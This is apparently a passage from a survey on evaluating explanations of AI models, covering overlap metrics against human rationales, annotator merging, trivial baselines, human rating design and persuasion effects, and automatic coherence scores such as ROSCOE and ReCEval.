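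*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, a test that uses such annotations. It records a hit if the highest-scoring point in the explanation's heatmap falls on the object, and a miss otherwise. Accuracy is the proportion of hits. *There and Back Again* (2020) allows an error of 15 pixels, calculates accuracy separately for each class of object and then averages the classes. It also reports results for difficult images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and another class of object is present.

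The difficult images matter because large objects in the middle are easy to hit. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre of the image is surprisingly accurate. Images that contain another object also test whether the heatmap is specific to the class. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an ordinary heatmap for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra in the picture.

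A single point is also only a small part of an explanation, so one pixel on the dog is enough for a hit even if the rest of the heatmap lies on the background. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a version that instead divides the total importance inside the box by the total for the whole heatmap.

A poor match can reveal what a classifier relies on, as with the huskies and the snow, and *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) argues that misses may therefore be the most insightful cases. When Zhang and colleagues' classifier tagged a family photograph "father", the heatmap highlighted mostly the child. Scored against a box around the man, that heatmap would count as a miss, yet it suggests that the classifier associates fathers with the presence of children.

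A heatmap that hits the object can also be uninformative. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) cites earlier findings that some methods produce the same heatmap regardless of which output they are explaining, or even regardless of the network's parameters.

### Merging several annotators

The three annotators of the film review marked different words, so a researcher who wants a single reference has to merge their marks. A majority reference keeps the words that at least two of them marked, "superb" and "funny". A union keeps every word that anyone marked, which gives B's five words. An intersection keeps only the word that all three marked, "superb". The table gives the token F1 against each reference for both models and for a trivial baseline that highlights all 11 words.

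| Reference | Model X | Model Y | Every word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Union | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Intersection | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Mean over A, B and C separately | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Model X gets a perfect score against the majority reference, and Model Y gets one against the union. When the union is the reference, highlighting every word scores higher than Model X. Readers therefore learn little about a highlight from "token F1 = 0.57" unless the paper also gives the merging rule.

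A majority reference removes words that only one careless annotator marked, but here it also removes "actress", which identifies who is superb. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared unions with intersections on the hate speech dataset HateXplain. When four fine-tuned language models were given only the marked words, the confidence of all four fell less with the union than with the intersection. This is partly expected, since a union keeps more of the text, but the models also mostly learned better from unions, which suggests that the disputed words carried useful information.

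The exact definition of a majority also matters. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) keep a word if at least 50% of the annotators who marked anything on that item chose it. This requires two of three annotators but only one of two, so with two annotators the "majority" is the union of their highlights. A threshold of "more than 50%" would give the intersection instead.

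A graded or "soft" reference avoids the choice by scoring each word by the share of annotators who marked it. "Superb" gets 1, "funny" gets 0.67, and "actress", "is" and "and" get 0.33 each. This preserves more information, but the standard AUPRC formula requires a yes-or-no label for each word, so a paper should explain how it uses the shares.

### Majority, union and graded references for hate speech

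Muscato and colleagues studied how the choice of reference affects training and evaluation on HateXplain and on the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain. They re-implemented two methods for training a classifier with human marks. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains a model to predict which words people marked and then to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA), developed by Eilertsen and colleagues, trains the model to classify posts while bringing its attention weights, which control how much it draws on each word, closer to the human marks. In both cases the attention weights serve as the explanation.

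They trained versions on majority, union and graded references, and also on randomly sampled words as an alternative reference. They call token F1 and IOU F1 "hard" metrics because both need a yes-or-no highlight, and AUPRC a "soft" metric because it uses graded scores. These are some of the results for HateXplain:

| Method | Training reference | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
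| MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA | Random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA | Graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

For MRP, training on the union instead of the majority more than tripled IOU F1 but cut AUPRC by about two thirds, so the better version depends on which score is used. Across the ten versions tested on HateXplain, IOU F1 and AUPRC were almost uncorrelated (0.01), while Token F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.50. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agree more, the two correlations were 0.35 and 0.65.

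The version trained on randomly sampled words has the highest IOU F1 in the table. Its lead over the majority version is small, and Muscato and colleagues used a single random seed, so another run could easily reverse their order. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that a good IOU F1 on this dataset shows that a model has learned people's reasons.

Muscato and colleagues conclude that hard and soft metrics both favour softer references, which they take to include unions. The evidence for overlap with human marks is mixed. The graded version of SRA leads on token F1 and AUPRC in HateXplain, but the majority version leads on all three measures in HateBRXplain (IOU F1 0.716, token F1 0.745, AUPRC 0.831).

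In the film review example, the models stayed the same and only the reference changed. In this experiment, each reference also produced a differently trained model, and AUPRC used graded human marks while the F1 measures used binary ones. The paper does not make clear whether every version was scored against the same binary reference. The experiment therefore shows that these choices matter a great deal, but not how much each contributes.

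Both classifiers were BERT-type models, which are much smaller than current large language models and don't write explanations. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also note that attention weights may not reflect a model's reasoning. Their figures should not be applied to the highlights a large language model gives when asked which words mattered.

### Trivial baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a method could get with no understanding of the text. If humans highlighted a share d of the words, highlighting every word has precision d and recall 1, so its F1 is 2d / (1 + d). Kamp and colleagues calculated that human highlights cover an average of 46% of the words in SST's film-review excerpts. At that density, highlighting every word has an F1 of about 0.63.

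AUPRC has a similar baseline. On a long text, a random ranking scores roughly d, because about that share of any randomly chosen group of words will be in the reference. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.449 on SST for random scores, close to the 46% of words that people mark. In the same experiment, Integrated Gradients, the sensitivity-based method that ranked first under one of Chiang and Lee's instructions, got 0.481. Without the random baseline, 0.481 might look like moderate agreement with people.

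DeYoung and colleagues published random baselines for all of ERASER. Their table compares them with attention, with simple gradients, and with LIME, which alters the text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The AUPRC values are:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
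| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |

LIME has its highest AUPRC on CoS-E, but random scores do better there. Attention has a lower AUPRC on Evidence Inference than on CoS-E, but its Evidence Inference score is 36 times the random baseline. Averaging AUPRC over datasets would hide how each score compares with its baseline, so papers should print the two together. For images, the equivalent baseline is always pointing at the centre.

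### How well people match each other

Agreement between human annotators is the comparison at the other end of the scale. In the film review, the F1 is 0.57 between annotators A and B, 0.67 between A and C, and 0.33 between B and C, with a mean of 0.52. A model with a mean F1 of 0.52 against individual annotators would match them about as well as they match one another.

This works only if researchers compare people and models in the same way. The three annotators have a mean F1 of 0.75 when scored against the majority reference instead of one another, partly because each person's marks helped form it. A model scored against that reference should be compared with people scored against a merged reference, preferably one made without their own marks.

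Muscato and colleagues report a mean IOU between annotators of 0.35 on what is apparently HateXplain (the paper prints the name of the Portuguese dataset twice) and 0.67 on HateBRXplain. A mean IOU of 0.35 corresponds to a mean token F1 of at most 0.52, while the best model on HateXplain had a token F1 of 0.681. The model's higher score doesn't mean it explained the posts better than people, because it was scored against a merged reference, which smooths out individual habits and so is easier to match than another person's marks.

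ERASER's human scores compare people's marks with existing or merged ones, which makes them somewhat more suitable for judging models. On FEVER, the best model had a token F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.87 for people. On the film reviews the figures were 0.32 and 0.80, and on BoolQ 0.13 and 0.62. These gaps suggest that models could improve, though the human scores come from the same comparisons as the kappas given earlier and have the same limits.

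The ceiling also depends on how people produce the reference highlights. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* compared the words people deliberately marked in sentiment excerpts with eye-tracking data. The marked words agreed more with a model's highlights (0.46) than with the words people looked at (0.31).

### When the model predicts another label

People usually mark words that support the correct label. If the model predicts a different label, their marks are reasons for an answer it did not give.

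Suppose a model wrongly calls the film review negative and highlights "plot drags". This is a sensible reason for its prediction, but it shares no words with the majority reference, so its F1 is 0. If the model highlighted "superb" and "funny" for the same prediction, its F1 would be 1.00, even though those words support the opposite label.

Chan and colleagues found this problem in a method that selects words, predicts from them alone, and is trained to bring its selection closer to human highlights. Its highlights had high token F1 and AUPRC. In a study with 50 sentences from SST, five people saw each sentence with its highlights and guessed whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative". They were right only 41.2% of the time, which is worse than chance. Chan and colleagues explain that the model often predicted the wrong label while its highlights still resembled human reasons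 for the right one. Readers who relied on the highlights would therefore guess the correct label instead of the one the model had predicted.

The participants were also more confident in their guesses with this method than with the other three automatic methods. When they saw the model's label, they rated the fit between highlight and label 2.97 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for human highlights. The sample was small and the participants agreed only slightly in these ratings, but the 41.2% is far below the 72.0% to 83.6% for the other methods.

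The mismatch matters less when the model is more accurate. In the AUPRC comparison by DeYoung and colleagues, the e-SNLI model had an F1 of 0.960, so few items were affected. The CoS-E model answered only 48.7% of questions correctly. Unless DeYoung and colleagues left out the wrong answers, which the paper does not mention, more than half of the CoS-E comparisons used reasons for an answer the model hadn't chosen.

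One solution, which the DFKI catalogue takes from earlier work, is to score only items on which the model is correct and sufficiently confident. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves out the errors, for which a user may need an explanation most. Researchers could instead show people the model's label and ask them to mark the words that best support it. This would cover the errors too, but researchers would have to collect new marks whenever another model made different mistakes. A paper can at least report overlap separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

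### Tasks with well-marked evidence

Overlap can still be useful despite these problems. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues that similarity to human marks can be desirable in some applications even if it does not perfectly reflect how the network reasons. Overlap is most useful in the case described earlier, where the user wants evidence and annotators have marked all of it. Recall then shows how much of the evidence the system found, and precision shows how much irrelevant text the user has to read.

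Overlap is also more informative when the system can predict only from the text it selects. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, because researchers know which passages reached the part that makes the prediction. For a fact-checking system of this kind, high overlap shows that the system based its verdict on the sentences people would cite, but not how it reasoned from them.

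Models can also be trained on human highlights, as in MRP and SRA. Overlap on new texts then shows whether the model has learned to find the kind of words people mark. This may take few examples: Chan and colleagues trained a model to highlight words in SST with human marks on 0.5% of the training items, and it had an AUPRC of around 0.75, compared with 0.449 for random scores. Whether developers should optimise this score is a separate question, because doing so risks producing plausible but unfaithful explanations.

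Some developers hope that human marks will also improve a model's predictions. Kamp and colleagues tested this by training four models to pay more attention to the marked words. On average over three runs, the marks improved performance on six to eight of 14 task versions, depending on the model. The clearest gain came when BERT detected arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The two models that process text only from left to right, as most large language models do, did not benefit on either version of that task.

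## Asking people to rate written explanations

Word-by-word comparison suits highlights better than written explanations. Two written explanations may share no words and may give different reasons that are both valid. In *e-ViL*, Kayser and colleagues (2021) give the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" The answer "yes" could be right because she has a big smile or because her team just scored a goal.

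### Similarity to a human explanation

Researchers still often score a written explanation by its similarity to one a person wrote. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) states the underlying assumption that the more words and word sequences the two texts share, the more likely the explanation is to be good. BLEU and ROUGE both count these shared words and sequences.

Suppose the human explanation of the film review is "The reviewer finds the plot slow, but the praise for the actress outweighs that." A model could give the same reason in entirely different words, such as "Superb acting matters more here than weak pacing." It could also get the review wrong using the same 14 words, as in "The reviewer finds the actress slow, but the praise for the plot outweighs that."

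BERTScore is meant to handle different wordings. The language model BERT turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists. For a reference r and a candidate explanation c, recall is the average, over the words in r, of each word's similarity to its closest match in c:

recall = (1 / |r|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

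Precision does the same for the words in c, and F1 combines precision and recall. The score gives credit for synonyms, but a different valid reason still scores badly. The sentence with "actress" and "plot" swapped would probably still score well, since every word has a close match.

Kayser and colleagues compared ten such measures with human ratings of 3,566 explanations from four models that answer questions about images. The table shows Spearman correlations, which equal 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. METEOR also matches synonyms and word stems, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings of text.

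| Measure | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The correlations are highest for VQA-X, where many explanations are simple, and lowest for VCR, whose questions about film scenes require common sense. Kayser and colleagues suggest that there are more ways to explain the same thing in VCR because its explanations are more speculative.

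Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked people to rate explanations of Bayesian networks for clarity and informativeness. The best of 11 automatic metrics had an average correlation of only 0.39 with these ratings, while the clarity and informativeness ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

Automatic measures seem to capture an explanation's language better than its content. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model that added information found in neither the image nor the text, and the model's METEOR and BERTScore results did not reveal this.

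Automatic metrics that compare a text with a reference work better when there is only one meaning to convey. *BERTScore* (2019) compared metrics with human judgments of how well a shortened text kept the meaning of the original, and found a correlation of 0.64 for BERTScore recall and 0.46 for BLEU. In *BenGER* (2026), BLEU had a correlation of 0.70 with blind human grades for 45 solutions to German legal problems, while a metric based on sentence meaning reached only 0.32. But the graders' rubric was based on the same reference solution that BLEU used, so we would expect some agreement. Few explanation tasks have such a reference solution.

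Similarity scores can also penalise a model for not writing like a person. *EVADE* (2025) found that explanations by language models resembled human ones less than human explanations resembled one another, especially in sentence structure and meaning. Researchers still use these scores, and Sun reports BLEU and BERTScore as signs of how plausible users would find explanations. The scores are easy enough to compute for comparing versions of a model during development, but they can't replace human ratings.

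### What to ask raters

Kayser and colleagues' rating procedure is a useful template. Raters first answered the question about the image themselves, then judged whether the model's explanation justified the answer. The researchers discarded a rating if the rater had answered the question wrong. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0, and the explanation's score was the average over three raters.

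An average can hide disagreement. "Yes", "weak yes" and "no" average 0.56, and so do "weak yes", "weak yes" and "weak no", although only the first set includes a "no". *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) counts an explanation as acceptable if at least two of three annotators accept it. This is easier to interpret but discards the strength of their opinions. Publishing the individual ratings lets readers calculate either measure.

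A single question also mixes several properties. These explanations of why the film review is positive each have a different fault:

| Property | Question for the rater | Explanation that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Is everything it states correct? | "The reviewer loved the plot." |
| Relevance | Does it bear on the answer? | "The review has eleven words." |
| Sufficiency | Is it enough to support the answer? | "The reviewer mentions the actress." |

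Persuasiveness needs its own question, because "The reviewer loved the plot" could easily persuade someone who hasn't read the review.

Kayser and colleagues asked raters to select each explanation's main shortcomings. Their own model, e-UG, had the highest overall score, but a single score would not have shown that it described images more accurately than an older model, PJ-X, while hardly improving on how well it justified its answers. Raters found 15.9% of e-UG's explanations untrue to the image, compared with 25.0% of PJ-X's. They found that 25.0% of e-UG's explanations did not sufficiently justify the answer, compared with 26.4% of PJ-X's.

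Raters can also choose the better of two explanations. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022) had three annotators compare explanations from two systems for 100 items, in shuffled order. They chose the one they preferred overall and, separately, the one that stated the point of conflict explicitly. Choosing avoids the problem that one person's "weak yes" is another's "yes", but the preferred explanation may still be bad. Similar explanations can also be hard to choose between. Palta and colleagues had four annotators pick the most convincing of four models' arguments, and the annotators reported this difficulty.

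### What raters see, and in what order

People rating how well an explanation justifies a model's answer should see that answer, preferably after answering the question themselves. Otherwise, they have to guess what the explanation is meant to support.

Researchers must also decide how to score explanations of wrong answers. Kayser and colleagues collected ratings only for explanations of correct answers, then multiplied the average rating by the model's accuracy to get an overall score. This is equivalent to giving every explanation of a wrong answer a zero, so a model cannot score well with a few good explanations and many wrong answers. However, the score does not measure how convincing the explanations of wrong answers are, and those are the ones most likely to mislead a user.

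Earlier explanations can influence later ratings, since a mediocre explanation may look good after several bad ones. Kayser and colleagues had annotators evaluate one model at a time. For every question, the annotators also rated a human explanation without knowing which was which. The human explanations provided a common point of comparison for all the models and a realistic top score. They averaged 79.3 out of 100, while e-UG's explanations averaged 68.5.

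### A worked rubric

A rubric breaks the overall judgement into smaller ones. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues based theirs on the rubrics teachers use to mark essays. Before starting, raters establish the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation. They then answer a series of yes-or-no questions, which sort explanations into three types:

- **Commentary.** It states a choice and a reason. A good one has correct grammar, suitable words and sentences that connect smoothly. It is also concise, appropriate to the context and coherent.
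- **Justification.** It adds evidence, which must be plausible.
- **Argument.** It also tries to persuade, with emotional appeals and qualifiers, and its stance must be clear.

"The review is positive because the praise outweighs the complaint" states a choice and a reason, so it is at least a commentary. If it passes all six tests for a commentary, the rater looks for evidence. Adding "since 'superb' is much stronger than 'drags'" would presumably make it a justification, and the rater would then judge whether this evidence is plausible.

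The process stops at the first type whose tests the explanation fails, so a wordy explanation with excellent evidence gets the same label, "bad commentary", as an incoherent one. Lack of conciseness accounted for about 97% of the bad commentaries from open language models and 99% of those from closed ones. Human-written explanations failed more often on coherence or grammar. For a reader who doesn't mind length, the separate answers are more useful than the final label.

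Two expert raters applied the rubric to 920 explanations of 80 items, which covered commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading. Their agreement was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the individual questions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed their own agreement measure, which penalises disagreements according to how far apart the two ratings are in the hierarchy. The paper's main description does not mention a correction for chance, so these figures are not comparable with kappas.

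Some of this agreement could be due to chance, because most of the explanations were justifications and few were bad. If two raters each called 90% of explanations good at random, they would agree on about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The figures suggest that two trained people can apply the rubric consistently, but a kappa for each question would show which judgements are reliable. The paper's quality results also average in ratings from a third rater, the language model GPT-4o.

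### How far raters agree

The rating study by Chan and colleagues, described earlier, shows how low agreement between raters can be after correction for chance. Five people used the highlights in 50 film-review sentences to guess the model's label. They also rated their confidence and how well each highlight fitted the model's actual label.

Chan and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. It was 0.25 for the guesses, 0.13 for confidence and 0.16 for fit. Standard Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 5, so it probably understates agreement on confidence and fit. This problem doesn't affect the guesses, which had only two options, yet agreement on them was still low. Chan and colleagues conclude that plausibility is difficult to measure.

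Agreement also varied between items. All five people gave the top rating to the highlighted words "good actress" for a positive prediction. All five gave the bottom rating when a model classified "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as positive. They disagreed more about another method's highlight for the same sentence, which averaged 2.60. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026) found a similar pattern in ratings of text describing compiled programs. Three annotators differed by two or more points on 253 of 1,233 outputs, mainly those of medium quality, but generally agreed on clearly good and clearly poor ones.

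This makes a rating of a single mediocre explanation unreliable. An average over many explanations can still distinguish two methods if the difference is large, but small differences between averages deserve little weight.

The ratings also contradicted the overlap scores:

| Method | Token F1 on SST | Mean rating of fit (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| UNIREX (DLM-FP) | 72.8 | 3.96 |
| A2R+P | 71.0 | 2.97 |
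| SGT+P | 51.0 | 3.64 |
| UNIREX (AA-FP) | 50.2 | 3.26 |

A2R+P had nearly the highest overlap but the lowest rating. Its highlights resembled human reasons for the correct label even when it had predicted the wrong one.

The same problem can arise with written explanations. If a model calls the film review negative and writes "the actress is superb", its text may closely match a human explanation of the correct label, but a rater who sees the prediction will reject it. The kappas, however, don't apply to written explanations. A written explanation states how its reason supports the answer, which may help raters agree, but raters may also disagree about its wording, length and tone.

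### When a score becomes a target

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether the scores on a public leaderboard reflect what people think of the explanations. The leaderboard was for HotpotQA, in which a system uses Wikipedia articles to answer a question and selects the sentences that support its answer. The explanations therefore differ only in which sentences the systems select.

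In one example, the question is how large the desert around the town of Ghanzi is. Two sentences support the answer. One places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, and the other gives the Kalahari's area. A system answered correctly but selected the first sentence and an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. One of its two sentences was right, so its F1 was 0.5. If the system had selected the sentence with the area instead of the first one, its F1 would still have been 0.5, but the selection would have been far more useful for checking the answer.

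The study included ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each of 75 crowd workers saw the output of only one system, for 25 questions in random order. They rated whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct, and whether it helped them understand how the model had reached that answer. One participant said they could see why the model "thought it" but that the explanation gave them no useful information, which shows why these are separate questions.

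Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5. Answer scores tracked people's judgements of whether the answers were correct. But in a statistical analysis that grouped measures by how they varied together, no explanation score matched any particular human rating. Joint F1, the score that determined the ranking, combines the answer and the supporting sentences, and it was not grouped with any human rating.

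Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations with joint F1 for systems submitted in successive 12-month windows. The correlations fell from moderately positive to weak and even negative. The researchers attribute this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. Developers may have found ways to raise joint F1 without making explanations better for readers.

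The weak correlations are consistent with the results for written explanations, but there is less evidence for a decline over time. Only ten real systems had human ratings, so each window contained few of them. Each system also had its own five raters, so some of the differences between systems may come from differences between the raters.

### Explanations that change the judgement

An explanation can also change a rater's opinion of the answer, as GPT-4o's arguments did in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs, with five people rating each pair in each condition. The table shows how much each kind of argument changed the mean rating on the five-point scale.

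| Answer | Question set | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Social IQA | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Correct | CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| Wrong | Social IQA | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| Wrong | CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

The arguments in favour matter most for evaluating explanations, because a model normally argues for its own answer. With an argument in favour, people still rated correct answers higher than wrong ones, but the gap was smaller than without arguments. It fell from 1.76 points to 1.03 in Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.05 in CommonsenseQA.

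An overall average hides this effect because the two shifts largely cancelled out. Across right and wrong answers together, arguments in favour changed the mean rating by 0.1 points in Social IQA and not at all in CommonsenseQA. Researchers should therefore report ratings separately for right and wrong answers.

The wording of the scale may have contributed to the effect. Its middle option was "plausible", and GPT-4o's task was to argue that the answer was plausible, so some raters may have taken the argument as a suggestion to choose the middle option. The size of the effect could also differ elsewhere, because the comparison ratings came from an earlier study and all the arguments came from one model.

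If raters see an explanation before they judge the answer, their judgement partly measures how persuasive the explanation was. This applies to the correctness ratings in Schuff and colleagues' study, where participants saw the answer and explanation together. Persuasiveness can also inflate ratings of the explanation itself, because a rater convinced of a wrong answer may well agree that the explanation "justifies" it.

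Kayser and colleagues asked raters for their own answer first, which gives a judgement that the explanation has not influenced. Researchers can then show the explanation and ask again. The change in raters' answers measures how much the explanation persuaded them. Comparing cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong shows whether explanations persuade people of the truth or of whatever the model answered.

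### Reporting a rating

A rating is a group's average answer to a particular question under particular conditions, so a report should give the wording of the question, the scale, who the raters were, and what they had seen. It should also give how much the raters agreed and how human explanations scored when rated the same way. For e-UG, an accurate report would be: "Crowd workers who had answered the question correctly themselves gave the model's explanations of its correct answers 68.5 out of 100 for justifying the answer, and human explanations 79.3."

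Raters judged justification and could choose "weak yes", so it would be wrong to say that the explanations are 68.5% correct. Showing that they are useful would need a different study. As the title of a 2022 paper on written explanations by Kunz, Jirenius and colleagues puts it, *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*. Even a high rating for "helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer", one of Schuff and colleagues' questions, shows only that people felt they understood, because they had no way to check the explanation against what the model had done.

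## Checking whether an explanation is coherent

Human ratings are slow to collect, and readers can easily miss a contradiction between the third and the thirtieth step of a reasoning trace. A program can look for such faults in the text itself, without comparing it to a human rationale.

Suppose a model has to solve this problem: "Ana buys three tickets at $8 each and pays with $30. How much change does she get?" A coherent trace would be "Three tickets cost 3 × 8 = $24. The change is 30 − 24 = $6. The answer is $6." Whether the statements of an explanation fit together and support its conclusion comes down to five checks:

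- No two statements contradict each other. The trace fails this check if one step gives the cost as $24 and another gives it as $21.
- Each step follows from earlier steps or from the input. "Three tickets cost $26" does not.
- The steps support the conclusion. They don't if the working arrives at $6 and the answer is $8.
- Nothing needed is missing. A trace that starts with "30 − 24 = 6" never shows where the 24 comes from.
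- Explanations of related answers agree. They conflict if the model, when asked about Ana's total, explains that each ticket costs $9.

Papers divide these checks up differently. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) call a step "valid" if it contains no error of logic or calculation, and "coherent" if the earlier steps supply what it needs. They consider coherence more subjective than their other criteria. For example, one dataset treats "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step, and another as unnecessary.

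### Contradiction and entailment scores

Many automatic checks use a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task in e-SNLI. Given two texts, an NLI model outputs a probability for each of the three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. For "Three tickets cost $24" and "Three tickets cost $21", a good model should put nearly all the probability on contradiction.

*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) defines three kinds of coherence for an explanation of a claim. The explanation has strong global coherence if every sentence in it entails the claim, weak global coherence if no sentence in it contradicts the claim, and local coherence if its sentences do not contradict one another.

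Strong global coherence is too strict for most explanations with several steps. For example, "Three tickets cost $24" does not entail that Ana gets $6 in change unless the reader also knows what she paid. Strong global coherence is also hard to measure automatically. *RU22Fact* (2024) compared NLI models with human judgements and found the models reliable for weak global coherence and local coherence, but apparently poor for strong global coherence.

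The choice of NLI model can change a coherence score greatly. In *Tell Me Why* (2024), the local coherence of the same explanations by the language model Vicuna-13B ranged from 6.74 to 43.51 across four NLI models. Another language model, Mistral-7B, scored 43.75 with the NLI model that gave Vicuna 6.74. Vicuna and Mistral could therefore have looked equally coherent if separate papers had tested them with different NLI models. However, Llama-70B scored highest, Mistral second and Vicuna third under each of the three NLI models with results for all three language models.

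Checking statements in pairs also misses some contradictions. "Every film she stars in is a comedy", "She stars in this film" and "This film is not a comedy" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (2024) therefore defines a coherent explanation as one with no contradictory subset of statements, of any size. This is the better definition, but the number of subsets doubles with every added statement, so most scores use pairs.

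### ROSCOE's self-consistency score

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed a set of scores for step-by-step explanations. The self-consistency score takes every pair of steps and uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that they contradict each other. If the steps are h₁, …, h_N and this probability is p(hᵢ, hⱼ), then

self-consistency = 1 − max p(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs with j < i

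Suppose an explanation has three steps, and the three pairs of steps have contradiction probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.91. The score is 1 minus the highest probability, or 1 − 0.91 = 0.09. Subtracting the average instead would give 0.67, which would hide a near-certain contradiction. A related score, source consistency, applies the same formula to each step paired with each sentence of the input. Golovneva and colleagues take the maximum there because they consider a contradiction anywhere to be a failure of the whole argument.

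Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long traces. Three steps form three pairs, but 30 steps form 435. If an NLI model wrongly reported a contradiction for 1% of pairs, independently of one another, a 30-step trace with no contradictions would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm. The score also drops when a model corrects itself, as in "The tickets cost $21. No, 3 × 8 is 24." Recording which pair produced a low score is therefore useful, because someone can then read the two steps.

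ROSCOE also has a score for missing steps, but it requires a reference explanation written by a person. For each reference step, the program finds the most similar step in the model's explanation. The score is the similarity of the worst match. An explanation that solves the problem by another valid route will seem to have missing steps.

### ReCEval's correctness and informativeness

An invented statement need not contradict anything. "Ana has brought two friends" is compatible with every step of the ticket problem, so a contradiction check would miss it. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, also test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. They split a step such as "Ana buys three tickets at $8 each, so she pays $24" into its premises (before "so") and its conclusion, and compute three scores:

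within-step correctness = P(premises entail conclusion)

between-step correctness = 1 − max P(r contradicts conclusion), where r is any sentence of the input or any earlier conclusion

information gain = log p(answer | steps up to and including this one) − log p(answer | earlier steps only)

For information gain, language models estimate how probable the answer is with and without the step. If the step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.10 with natural logarithms. A step that repeats the previous one leaves the probability at 0.6, so it has a gain of zero. The answer is the one the model gave, so a step towards a wrong answer still counts as informative. On each measure, the explanation gets the score of its worst step.

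One of Prasad and colleagues' examples is the question of what keeps the Moon orbiting the Earth. The first step in a model's explanation is that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, so both are planets. The conclusion does not follow, and it would not help answer the question even if it did.

Strict entailment can unfairly penalize ordinary writing, which leaves out obvious premises. The model's next step, that gravity causes orbits and so causes the Moon to orbit the Earth, omits the premise that the Moon orbits the Earth. Prasad and colleagues offer a looser version of within-step correctness, which measures how much the premises help a language model produce the conclusion. They acknowledge that their scores may still work badly when a step relies on a lot of unstated knowledge.

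### How well the scores find errors

Both papers test their scores with Somers' D, which uses all pairs of explanations that differ in quality, such as one with an error and one without. D is the share of these pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a useless one. If there are no ties, a D of 0.36 means the score ranks 68% of the pairs correctly.

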